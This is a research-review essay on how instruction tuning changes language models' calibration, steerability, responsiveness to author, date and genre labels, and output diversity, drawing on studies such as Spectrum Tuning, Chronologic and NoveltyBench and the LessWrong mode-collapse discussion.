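The calibration errors show the overconfidence directly. The researchers sorted predictions into ten bins by probability and compared the average probability in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Gemma's error of 0.223 on the World Values Survey means its probabilities were off by about 22 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 points for its base model.

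Gemma and Qwen were less well calibrated on all five tasks after instruction tuning. Llama's calibration error was small before and after tuning, and it fell on four of the five tasks. On tasks with a small set of answers, loss rose in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it rose in 11 of 25 comparisons, fell in 3 and didn't differ significantly in the other 11. Severe miscalibration is therefore a result of particular tuning recipes, and not every instruction-tuned model has it.

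### How much of this is a failure to update?

Average loss depends on both a model's starting assumptions and its response to evidence. Suppose a tuned model gives "rain" a probability of 0.95 at the start of an unsigned diary, then changes its odds by exactly the right factor after the first entry. Its average loss on the second entry would be 1.40, compared with 0.63 for a correct predictor, even though it updates correctly. A better test of updating is how quickly the loss falls as the model sees more examples, since a model that ignores them will not improve from the tenth example to the twentieth.

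Accuracy is more informative here than loss because overconfidence alone doesn't change it. The 35 significant falls in accuracy are therefore the strongest evidence in *Spectrum Tuning* that something other than confidence changed. The falls could still come from a stronger preference for certain answers, which the examples fail to overcome. The researchers offer this as one hypothesis, alongside too much training on tasks with a single correct answer and overfitting to particular benchmarks, but they leave the question open.

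Predicting which chatbot reply a person preferred was an exception, accounting for two of the seven significant gains in accuracy. Developers tune assistants on this kind of judgment, so a tuned model may predict common preferences well even without examples of a particular person's choices. The gain therefore doesn't show that the model learned more from the examples. Gemma's loss on this task also tripled, even though its accuracy rose by almost seven points.

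The base models did not do especially well either. Guessing uniformly among three flights gives a loss of 1.10, and all three base models had higher losses, between 1.29 and 1.45. Part of the gap may be because the loss also penalizes probability given to anything that isn't a listed answer. But their accuracies were only 41% to 44%, so they can't have learned much about the travelers' tastes from the examples. All the models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

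Repeated games offer a more natural test, because each round adds evidence about how the players behave. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares how strongly base and tuned models' predictions correlate with 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Base models did better in 213 comparisons, almost ten times as many as tuned models. In one-round games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

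A person's next move in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma often depends on whether the other player has just betrayed them. If a model predicts these moves badly, it may be making poor use of the game's history, or it may be reading the history correctly but expecting people to follow the textbook strategy when they actually hold grudges or return favors.

### Training a model toward one side

Released models differ from their base models in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which part of tuning reduces steerability. Dierking and colleagues therefore trained their own models on a deliberately one-sided signal. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, written by GPT-4 and checked by research students. Each question offers two reasonable actions that express opposite poles of one of six cultural-value dimensions. In a question about travel, for example,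 planning the trip in detail expresses a high need for certainty, and leaving the itinerary open expresses a low one. Another dimension runs from collectivism to individualism.

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each pole, which gives twelve runs. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama. They tested on questions held out of training, including all questions about work and family. The paper calls the starting checkpoints base models, but GPT-4.1 mini is already an assistant. For that model at least, the experiments show the effect of further training, not of first turning a base model into an assistant.

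The evaluation used three multiple-choice tests. The neutral prompt names no perspective and measures the model's default. The steering prompt states one of two opposing perspectives as a principle and instructs the model to follow it without exception. A question counts as steerable only if the model prefers the requested answer for both perspectives, so a model that always picks the same side scores zero and one that guesses at random scores about 25%. The recognition prompt gives the same principle and answers, but asks which answer fits the principle better. Success again requires the correct answer for both perspectives.

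The researchers then removed the options and asked the model for a few sentences in its own words. Another model rated each response from 1 to 7. The table shows Llama's results, averaged over the twelve runs. The last column gives scores after a repair tested later in the experiment.

| Measure | Start | After one-sided SFT | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained pole on a neutral prompt | 50% | 100% | 90% |
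| Follows both poles when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes the answers for both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-text stance on a neutral prompt (4 = balanced, 7 = trained pole) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-text stance when told to take a pole, both poles averaged (7 = fully followed) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The first row shows default collapse. It was just as strong for topics missing from the training data, and it carried over to free text even though SFT had used only multiple-choice questions. The second row shows a near-total loss of steerability. An instruction to follow a principle "without exception" no longer affected which option the model chose.

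### More steps and larger β

Steerability fell quickly. After 48 updates, out of at least 1,300 in a full run, it had already dropped from 88% to 27%.

With DPO, default collapse in GPT-4.1 mini was nearly complete at every reward weight β tested, but steerability fell from above 80% at β = 0.5 to below 25% at β = 20. So a developer can give a model a firm default without making it much harder to steer, as long as β isn't too high.

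With RLHF, the default depended strongly on β. Llama chose the trained pole on 52% of neutral questions at β = 5, on 69% at β = 20, and usually on more than 90% at β = 50 and above. Multiple-choice steerability declined during training at every β, and declined faster when β was larger.

In free text, by contrast, steerability after RLHF declined with the length of training but didn't get worse with larger β. The final score was 4.31 at β = 10, close to ignoring the instruction, and 5.38 at β = 1000. This is surprising because a low β is supposed to keep a model near its starting point. The likely reason is that the KL penalty in these runs covered only the relative probabilities of the two answer options. Nothing in the objective constrained the rest of the model's output, and at β = 10 only 13% of its probability remained on the letters A and B.

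Training on majority opinion had almost the same effect as training on unanimous opinion. Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% of the training questions. The reward model still learned to score the majority's pole higher on most questions, because that was the better general rule. At β = 1000, the default reached 93%, compared with 92% for unanimous labels. With a 55/45 split, the reward differences were tiny, but the default still rose to 70%, so a slight majority among annotators can become a much larger one in the model.

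### Can't or won't

A model that fails to follow an instruction may be unable to identify the answer the instruction calls for, or it may identify that answer and still choose the other one. The recognition test is meant to separate these cases by checking whether the model can identify the right answers for both poles. By this test, most of the failures were due to inability. Recognition and steerability usually declined together, and steering rarely succeeded on questions where recognition failed.

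The recognition test does not settle whether the model still understood the principles. Its score of 11% is well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the model must often have chosen the trained pole's answer regardless of which principle it saw. This could be either because it no longer understood the principles or because the habit of choosing the trained answer had spread to every multiple-choice prompt of this kind.

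The free-text results favor the second interpretation. When told to argue for the opposing pole in its own words, the final model scored an average of 5.12, still on the requested side of the scale. It can still argue for that view, so it has kept some knowledge of it.

Steering also doesn't require recognition. Before training, Llama was steerable on 88% of questions but recognized the answers on only 76%, so on at least 12% of all questions it followed instructions despite failing the recognition test. A replication used political questions from Pew surveys, with the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans as the poles. One-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

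### Repairing steerability

Dierking and colleagues then trained the fully trained Llama models further on recognition questions alone, using correct answers for both poles. After a few updates, recognition and steerability had both risen from near zero to over 90%, and most models kept their default. The main exception was the model trained toward short-term orientation, which chose its trained pole on only 35% of neutral questions after this training. The Pew replication gave similar results. Steerability on political questions rose to 66%, and the default stayed at 90%.

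The repair shows that default collapse and steerability loss are separable, and that a fairly light intervention can reverse the loss. It doesn't show that lost recognition caused the steerability loss. The researchers point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between closely related tasks. Both prompts state a principle and ask for A or B, so training on either one teaches the model to base its answer on the principle.

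The repaired models had other problems. Seven of the twelve put less than 20% of their probability on the letters A and B, and one gave valid free-text answers only 21% of the time. The five models that kept at least half of their probability on the letters were still steerable on 95% of questions, so the main result doesn't depend on the damaged models.

The researchers are careful about what their training represents. Developers combine many objectives and values when they tune an assistant, whereas these runs pushed on a single dimension in a single direction, and each configuration ran only once. The experiments show that one-sided pressure can destroy steerability. They don't establish how much of it ordinary post-training destroys. (The same paper proposes a training objective that sets how often each perspective should appear by default.)

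### Obedience and inference

Following a stated perspective and learning from examples are different skills, and tuning can improve one while harming the other. A model given an instruction is told the target and succeeds by complying, whereas a model given examples has to infer the target and how certain to be about it. Post-training rewards compliance because raters like answers that do what the user asked. It seldom rewards estimating probabilities, such as a 60% chance that a stranger will choose the cheaper flight.

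*Spectrum Tuning* reports that tuned models followed instructions better than their base models but were less accurate in 35 of the comparisons that required learning from examples. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Gemma's score rose from 0.44 to 0.81 after tuning, Qwen's from 0.73 to 0.87 and Llama's from 0.30 to 0.79.

The scoring rules differ too. Dierking and colleagues check only which of two answers is more probable, so any probability above 0.5 for the correct answer counts as success. Suppose a person chooses the individualist answer to seven questions out of ten. A model that always assigns this answer a probability of 0.99 passes the steering test and is right 70% of the time. But its average log loss is 1.39, twice the 0.69 it would get by assigning each answer a probability of 0.5, while a model that assigns the individualist answer 0.7 has a loss of 0.61. A model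 that follows instructions closely can treat "individualist" as an instruction to give the individualist answer every time, although no real person is that consistent. This may help explain why the tuned models in Grief-Albert and colleagues' survey experiment exaggerated the differences between groups.

A base model can fail in the opposite way. It may infer a great deal from twenty survey answers but respond little to an instruction to be an individualist, because the text after such an instruction in an ordinary document doesn't always comply with it.

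For a predictor, learning from examples matters more than adopting a stated perspective, because most evidence in ordinary text is implicit and writers rarely state their values. Dierking and colleagues similarly note that assistants usually have to infer a user's perspective over the course of a conversation. A direct comparison would give a model the same information in both forms. One prompt would contain a person's first ten answers, another would contain an accurate summary of them, and both would ask for the eleventh. A good predictor should assign nearly the same probabilities in both cases, while a model that only follows explicit descriptions would be much more confident with the summary.

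## Responding to author, date and genre

Ordinary documents often show where they come from. A newspaper has a masthead and a date, a novel has its author's name on the cover, and the first line of a sermon gives its scripture passage. A predictor should use such clues without being told to, because "Boston, 1884" at the top of a page changes what is likely to follow.

### True labels and shuffled labels

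To test this, a researcher collects texts with known authors, dates or genres and puts the label above each one. The model scores every text xᵢ twice, once under its own label zᵢ and once under a label z̃ᵢ taken at random from the collection. For n texts,

average gain = (1/n) Σᵢ [log P(xᵢ | zᵢ) − log P(xᵢ | z̃ᵢ)].

Suppose each weather diary has a single entry and two authors each wrote half the diaries. A correct predictor's log-probability, in bits, averages −0.72 with the right name on the cover and −1.92 with the wrong one. Shuffling leaves the right name on half the diaries, so the shuffled average is −1.32 and the gain is 0.60 bits. Without a name, the average would be −1.00. The name therefore supplies 0.28 bits of information, and the other 0.32 bits arise because wrong names make the shuffled predictions worse than predictions made without a name.

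Comparing the true label with no label can show a gain that has nothing to do with what the label says. Suppose a model doesn't recognise a bare page as a weather diary and gives "rain" and "dry" a probability of 0.25 each. With any cover, it recognises the diary, and both probabilities rise to 0.5. The model gains a full bit from the cover while ignoring the name on it. Comparing the true name with shuffled names instead gives a gain of zero.

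An overconfident model can have a large gain and still predict poorly. A model that gives "rain" a probability of 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B has a gain of 1.99 bits, more than three times the correct predictor's, but its log score under the true names averages −1.34 bits, which is worse than ignoring the names. Tuned models are often overconfident, so a tester should fit a temperature first and report the score under true labels as well as the gain. Author and genre labels can also overlap. If A writes only sermons and B only recipes, swapping their names also swaps the expected genre. Shuffling names only among texts of the same genre and period avoids this.

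*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published version of this test. Its benchmark has 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question comes with a description of its source, such as a 1922 history by an Indian physician and nationalist. When the descriptions were shuffled, GPT-5.4's score fell from 90 to 84 on filling gaps in a text, from 93 to 86 on knowledge and inference, and from 68 to 54 on writing passages that the source might have contained. A tuned model can clearly use such labels. But another model scored the free-form answers, and the experiment had no base model for comparison.

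Researchers have compared three matched pairs of base and tuned models on genre and one pair on dates, but studies of imitating individual authors don't include such a comparison.

### An unrelated partner as a control

A study of conversation shows the value of the control. People tend to reuse grammatical constructions they have just heard, and *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) measures whether models do the same. Eight base models and their tuned versions replaced one speaker in 707 everyday conversations. A parser broke each turn into grammar rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", and Eberstadt counted how many of the partner's rules recurred in the reply.

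Tuning increased this overlap in all eight pairs, from 14–17% of the partner's rules to 19–26%. Tuned replies also overlapped more with turns from unrelated conversations, which the models had never seen, so the increase alone doesn't show that tuned models respond more to their partners. Tuned replies contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to match any turn. Replacing the unrelated turn with the real one multiplied the odds of a match by about 3.2 for base models and 2.4 for tuned ones. Among replies with equal amounts of structure, tuning lowered the odds of reuse by about 40%.

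This conclusion depends on measuring in odds. If a base model's replies match a rule from an unrelated turn 5% of the time, the fitted figures imply that they match a rule from the real turn about 15% of the time. For the tuned model, the figures imply a rise from 10% to 21%, which is 11 percentage points compared with the base model's 10. Odds are the more natural scale for a predictor, since evidence multiplies them, but the result is less decisive than it first appears. The real turn also shares a topic with the reply, so some of the overlap may come from the subject matter rather than the partner's grammar.

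### Individual writers

A sample of someone's writing can also serve as the label. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) used such samples to identify authors. An assistant model first rewrote every text in a neutral style. A second model was then given the neutral and original versions of a sample by one candidate, followed by the neutral version of the disputed text, and scored how likely the original of that text was. Because the neutral version already supplies the content, the sample mainly helps the model predict the style. The predicted author was the candidate whose samples produced the highest score. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model picked the right author for 70% to 89% of texts in three fiction datasets, but only 21% in a noisy collection of corporate emails.

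To decide whether two texts had the same author, they needed a baseline for each text. Subtracting the score without any sample worked badly because the first few words gained far more from a sample than later words did, which inflated the scores of short texts. A sample by any author probably helps with those first words by showing the model the format. They instead subtracted scores obtained with samples by randomly chosen authors, which is the shuffled-label control.

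A model that can recognise an author's style in this way can't necessarily write in it. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models imitate individual review writers.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, each model's outputs formed a separate cluster on a two-dimensional map, and those of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were far from the human reviews. The map distorts distances, but the clusters suggest that a model's own style often affects its output more than the sample does. Determining whether tuning is responsible would require testing the models' base versions.

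Demographic labels are a poor substitute for samples because they fit too many people. Six traits with five values each give 15,625 combinations, so in a country of 250 million adults, each combination fits 16,000 people on average. Kang and colleagues point out that two runs from the same short description may therefore invent conflicting details without either being wrong, since each run has drawn a different person who fits. To keep simulating one person, a researcher has to add each new detail to the context, or start from a long life story or samples of that person's conversation.

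Kang and colleagues also argue that post-training makes a model's persona largely independent of context. Their perplexity results are consistent with this claim but don't test it on its own. A direct test would replace a speaker's earlier turns with another speaker's and measure how much the perplexity of the real reply rises in the base model and in the post-trained model.

### Genre

The main genre studies give models the opening of a text instead of a genre label. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave models about 500 words from academic papers, news, fiction, speech, blogs or scripts and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then counted how often 66 grammatical and rhetorical features appeared in the model's continuation and in the human one. The models included base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B.

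Tuned models used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at two to five times the human rate, and nouns made from other words, such as "deforestation", at 1.5 to 2 times. The base Llama models were much closer to human rates. A simple classifier could tell a base model's text from human text about 75% of the time, and a tuned model's text more than 90% of the time. Larger models did not write more like humans than smaller ones.

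These averages show that tuning changed the models' default style, but a model with a changed default can still respond fully to genre. Suppose people use two such nouns per hundred words in fiction and six in academic prose. A model that uses four in fiction and twelve in academic prose triples its rate, as people do, while one that uses nine in both doesn't respond to genre at all. Some of the vocabulary results look more like the second case. GPT-4o used "tapestry" in 23% of its texts, although the collection ranged from academic papers to television scripts and people reserve such words for particular genres.

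Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, come closer to measuring the response itself, because they plot each text separately. They had models continue passages from a varied collection of British English and scored the results on six dimensions of style, such as narrative versus non-narrative. They also compared the two halves of each human text to measure how much style drifts when the author and genre stay the same. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B differed from the human continuations about as much as the two halves of a human text differed from each other.

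The tuned Llama failed completely on some texts, and those continuations all landed at nearly the same point on two of the dimensions. In the chat version of GPT-3.5, news and academic writing stayed roughly where they were in the completion version, but fiction moved even further from them. The completion version had also been through RLHF, so it isn't a true base model. Tuning can flatten the differences between genres or exaggerate them, as it did with the survey groups, and an average over all texts may hide both effects.

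The prompts also differed. Base models continued the passage without being told to, but tuned models needed an instruction because they otherwise tended to summarise the passage or answer questions in it. Adding ChatGPT's long default system prompt changed GPT-3.5's style considerably in every genre, but changing the temperature had no systematic effect.

### Writing as of a date

Early attempts to move a tuned model to another period by prompting failed. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905 to 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. A classifier then estimated when each continuation was written. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between these estimates and those for real passages was 0.31 with one example and 0.35 with twenty, so more evidence about the period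 didn't help. The divergence was only 0.006 for a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, and 0.002 for a version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on about two thousand passages. Human experts could often still tell the difference. Asked to find the real passage among four, they chose it 56% of the time and a fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time.

Prompting now works far better. On *Chronologic*, a similar classifier dated GPT-4o's answers 79 years too late on average, but GPT-6 Astra's only four. The date clearly affects the newer model's writing, sometimes too much. Underwood and colleagues describe novels full of misplaced "thees" and "thous" and exaggeratedly pious women. GPT-6 Astra scored 24 out of 100 on their measure of resemblance to authentic prose.

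The only matched pair is Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Underwood and colleagues scored it by the probabilities it gave to listed answers and by the answers it wrote itself.

| Measure | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities: filling gaps | 39.5% | 37.4% |
| Probabilities: passages from a given source | 24.9% | 23.8% |
| Probabilities: knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 25.1% |
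| Written answers: filling gaps | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Written answers: passages from a given source | 12.6 | 32.9 |
| Written answers: knowledge and inference | 20.3 | 22.6 |
| Written answers: average dating error | 30 years | 13 years |

Changing the readout reverses the ranking, as it did for opinion surveys. Tuning made the model better at answering a question but somewhat worse at recognising the right answer by its probability. Neither set of scores isolates the response to the date. The probability test compares right and wrong answers only under the true description, and many of the wrong ones are modern in style, so a model that always prefers old-fashioned prose does well without using the date. Underwood and colleagues suggest a better experiment, measuring how the probability of advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the date, nationality and genre in the description. They think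 no current model is good enough for this experiment.

### Knowing too much

Forecasters want a model that can predict as of an earlier date so that they can test it on past events, but its training data already includes what happened. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instructed models to act as if their knowledge ended in a given year. This changed the answer about 82.5% of the time for direct facts, such as who is president, and moved definitions towards a word's older meaning about 70% of the time. But it worked only 19.2% of the time when the later event merely affected the answer. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, not in 2021, when they were held because of the pandemic.

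This is a failure of conditioning. Let E stand for whether a pandemic strikes before the Games. The right prediction is

P(answer | 2018) = Σ_E P(answer | E, 2018) P(E | 2018).

If the chance of such a pandemic looked like 2% in 2018, the answer "2021" should get a probability of about 2% at most. A model that treats the pandemic as certain gives that answer nearly 100%, even if it never mentions the pandemic. In a subtle example of such a leak from *Time Machine GPT* (Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, 2024), a model associates "Enron" with "bankrupt" when it is supposed to be forecasting the company's future.

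Reasoning models did better on these indirect questions, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 70% of the time. Yet Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success on these questions from 50% to 25%. They suspect that the reasoning brought in later facts. Their own prompts, which have the model restate its cutoff and then list relevant facts with their dates, raised GPT-4o's success to 66%.

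Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events, all of which it could date correctly, had ever occurred. When the cutoff was set in the year of the event, the model answered correctly 67% of the time with the plain instruction and 91% with the two-step prompt. Missing knowledge can't explain the failures, so the model must have failed to set its knowledge aside. But the correct answer was "No" at every cutoff they compared, so a prompt that just made the model say "No" more often would score as well. Adding events from before the cutoff, for which the correct answer is "Yes", would control for this.

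Telling a model to pretend it is 2018 is also a strange way to condition a predictor on that date. Nobody in 2018 wrote prompts asking an AI to forget everything after 2018, so the prompt is evidence of a later date, and even a perfect predictor might well reveal later knowledge. These experiments therefore test instruction-following as much as conditioning. An unfinished newspaper page with a 2018 masthead would be a fairer test, especially for base models.

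### Building the label into training

Training a model only on old text avoids the need to make it forget later events. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on English text from 1700 to 1913. They measured the probability that it and similar models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events up to 2025. Models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to those of events after their cutoff, while a modern Llama model's probabilities stayed comparatively flat. Later information can still leak in, since Talkie-1930 could name the US president of 1936. Instruction tuning can also introduce modern language through the usual example responses, so Luo and colleagues allowed only responses built from the words of historical sources.

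A model trained only on text up to a certain date can't adapt to another date, but it could serve as a reference. If a modern model conditions well on a 1913 masthead, its predictions for the rest of the page should resemble those of a model trained on nothing later than 1913.

Developers can instead keep all the text and label it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts a document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of it during pre-training. Short topic labels written by another model worked about as well, but the domain's ending alone, such as .org, worked much worse. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) leaves the labels out of the loss, so the model learns to predict text from its source without learning to predict the source. It also leaves 10% of documents unlabelled so that the model can work without labels. These labels suit the shuffled-label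 test because the model has learned what they mean. A tester could swap Wikipedia's address for a forum's, before and after post-training, and measure how much of the gain from the correct label remains.

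## Variety of outputs

The simplest test of a tuned model is to give it the same prompt many times and measure how much the answers differ. This requires no survey results, dates or author labels. Tuned models usually give less varied answers than their base models. This loss of variety is probably the best-known side effect of post-training, but it is the weakest evidence about whether a model is still a predictor.

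### Measuring how much answers differ

The oldest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. Longer texts reuse more words, which lowers the ratio. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) therefore uses a version that divides instead by the number of different n-grams that random draws from the vocabulary would give at the same length.

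Embedding distance compares meanings instead. It is the average distance between the embeddings of each pair of answers. The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate how many different answers the set effectively contains. For n answers, put the similarity of every pair into an n × n table K, with ones on the diagonal, and find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n. These add up to one, and

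Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The Vendi score of n answers is 1 if they are all identical and n if no two are at all similar. It can distinguish between sets of answers that have the same average distance. Suppose 16 answers form two groups of eight, identical within each group and completely different between groups. The average distance is 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. If every pair instead had a similarity of 0.47, the average distance would still be 0.53, but the Vendi score would be 7.7.

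Contradiction-based diversity uses a classifier to label whether one answer entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It can distinguish "taxes should rise" from "taxes should not rise", which have similar embeddings. But two dinner suggestions can be completely different without contradicting each other, and a model that is merely inconsistent scores as high as one that represents several points of view.

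None of these measures checks whether an answer is any good. Yield does, because it is the number of distinct valid outputs among a fixed number of samples. If a model gives valid output i a probability of pᵢ, the expected yield from n samples is

Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Suppose a task has 100 valid outputs and the model produces 100 samples. A model that is always valid but puts 90% of its probability on one output, and spreads the rest equally over the others, has an expected yield of 10.5 distinct valid outputs. A model that produces nonsense half the time but is otherwise uniform over the valid outputs has an expected yield of 39. Yield is highest when the model is uniform over the valid outputs, even if people would write some of them far more often than others. It therefore measures how useful the model is to someone collecting answers, not how accurately it predicts what people would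 write.

The measures can disagree sharply. Suppose a user asks four times for something to do at the weekend. One model replies "Go for a walk in the woods", "Take a stroll through the forest", "Try hiking along wooded trails" and "Why not wander among trees". Another replies "Go for a walk", "Go for a swim", "Go for a drive" and "Go for a pizza". If the embeddings give every pair a similarity of 0.9 in the first set and 0.3 in the second, the scores are:

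| Measure | Four walks in the woods | Four different outings |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 91% | 44% |
| Distinct pairs of adjacent words | 100% | 50% |
| Average embedding distance | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Vendi score | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Yield, counting any change of wording as new | 4 | 4 |

Something similar happened when Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 stories per prompt from a base model, Olmo 3 7B, and from its reasoning version. After tuning, the word-based score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of stories from 6.9 to about 2.6. Anyone counting words would have concluded that tuning made the stories more varied. (They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. Base models tend to repeat phrases at low temperatures, which may explain part of its low score for wording.)

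### Valid but repetitive

*Spectrum Tuning* measures yield on 22 tasks that have many correct answers and a program to check them. Each model produced 100 outputs per task at a temperature of 1, and two outputs counted as different unless they matched exactly. The table gives the average yield over the same three pairs of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models as before.

| What the prompt contains | Base | Instruction-tuned |
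|---|---|---|
| A description of the task | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Both | 44.2 | 20.7 |

Given only a description, the base models produced valid outputs less than 20% of the time and the tuned models more than 70% of the time, but the tuned models mostly repeated the same few answers. About 5% of the valid outputs from the tuned Gemma and Qwen models were unique, compared with about 30% from the tuned Llama models. Adding three examples raised the base models' yield more than sixfold, presumably because the examples showed what kind of document to continue. The tuned models' yield rose less than twofold.

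The base models' advantage also held on 200 open-ended chat prompts, where people judged whether each answer was valid. The base version of Gemma, given four example conversations, produced a larger number of distinct valid answers than the tuned version, although more of its answers were invalid.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) shows more clearly how predictability can hurt a model's performance. It compared Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions in a game of hide and seek, where the opponent always searched the place the model was most likely to choose. A perfectly random player's win rate would exceed its loss rate by about 71 percentage points. At 70 billion parameters, the base model's margin was +51 points, and the tuned models' margins ranged from +6 to −38. In rock-paper-scissors, the base model again did best, but one model trained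 only with SFT came within seven points of it.

West and Potts also held poetry contests judged by people. The 70B base model wrote the poem rated most original on all four topics, but it wrote the most preferred poem on only one topic and the most pleasant on none. Raters' preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If the people who supply training comparisons have similar tastes, reward training would favour pleasant poems even without any pressure towards repetition. The experiment was small, however, with five poems per model on each topic.

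*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these comparisons by number of prompts, covers 1,100 requests such as "Tell me a riddle" or "List a capital city in Africa". Its classifier, trained to judge whether someone who had seen one answer would benefit from seeing another, agreed with human labels 79% of the time. Out of ten answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.8 different ones and GPT-4o gave 2.9. Small models gave more, up to 6.7 for Llama 3.2 1B, but that model was less useful than GPT-4o after accounting for quality. On 100 of the prompts, eight colleagues at one institution gave more varied answers than most of the models did. The 20 models date from early 2025 or before. Because all of them were tuned, *NoveltyBench* shows a gap between assistants and people but doesn't show that tuning caused it. Karouzos and colleagues cite another broad study,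 *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025), as finding a similar lack of variety across many model families and sizes.

### The forum exchange on mode collapse

Much of the early discussion of this loss took place on the forum LessWrong, beginning with Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher writing as janus. The post examines text-davinci-002, the OpenAI model whose equivocal answer about whether bugs are real interested Jozdien. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97, while an earlier base model spread its probability fairly evenly. The tuned model's answers also returned to a template after interruptions. When janus rewrote part of the answer about bugs and let the model continue, it often ended with much the same sentence, sometimes word for word.

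The original title attributed all this to RLHF. After learning that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples rather than training it with RLHF, janus added a correction and announced it separately in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*.

A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model didn't collapse to 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model's output was not consistently more spread out than the tuned models'. The post suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF may keep a model closer to its base model than ordinary fine-tuning does. It acknowledges that OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published soon afterwards, showed RLHF making a model overconfident.

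Commenters objected that the reply measured collapse by the entropy of the next token, since a model can have many choices of wording at every step and still produce the same outcome. They cited an OpenAI model that had trained too long on a reward for positive sentiment and ended every story with a wedding party. The reply's author agreed that collapse is hard to measure, and had also tried embeddings, but these put similar answers far apart. Both posts rest on a handful of prompts, and together they are decent evidence that fine-tuning without RLHF can cause collapse, but weak evidence that RLHF doesn't.

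### Removed noise and merged answers

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that most of the apparent loss of variety after tuning has two harmless causes. Tuning removes irrelevant and unhelpful answers, and it merges the content of several short answers into one long one.

One study sampled five answers to each of 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended requests, from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. On the disputed questions, the average vocabulary overlap between answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36 after tuning, but the answers also became 11 times as long. GPT-4 judged how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content appeared in the chat model's answer. It usually rated base answers unhelpful when they contained something the chat model had left out. The chat model explained both sides of most disputed questions,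 whereas the base model usually took one side.

The evidence is mixed on how much of the lost variety was noise from wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues checked this by measuring embedding distance among correct answers only. On a test of following checkable instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so little of it was noise. On short programming problems, only 38% remained.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models for programs that do anything at all with a given kind of input, and counted two programs as different if they produced different outputs. Tuned models, including those trained on preferences, wrote more distinct working programs than base models, because so few of the base models' programs ran. Among working programs, however, those from preference-trained models were less varied than those from models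 trained only with SFT.

Lake and colleagues' explanation works well for the first row of the *Spectrum Tuning* table, where tuned models have twice the base models' yield, but fails for the other two rows. Yield already excludes invalid outputs, and in those rows base models given examples still produced about twice as many distinct valid ones. Merging is unlikely to explain the difference either, because the checker accepts or rejects each output as a whole. It is also unlikely to explain differences in random numbers or hide-and-seek moves.

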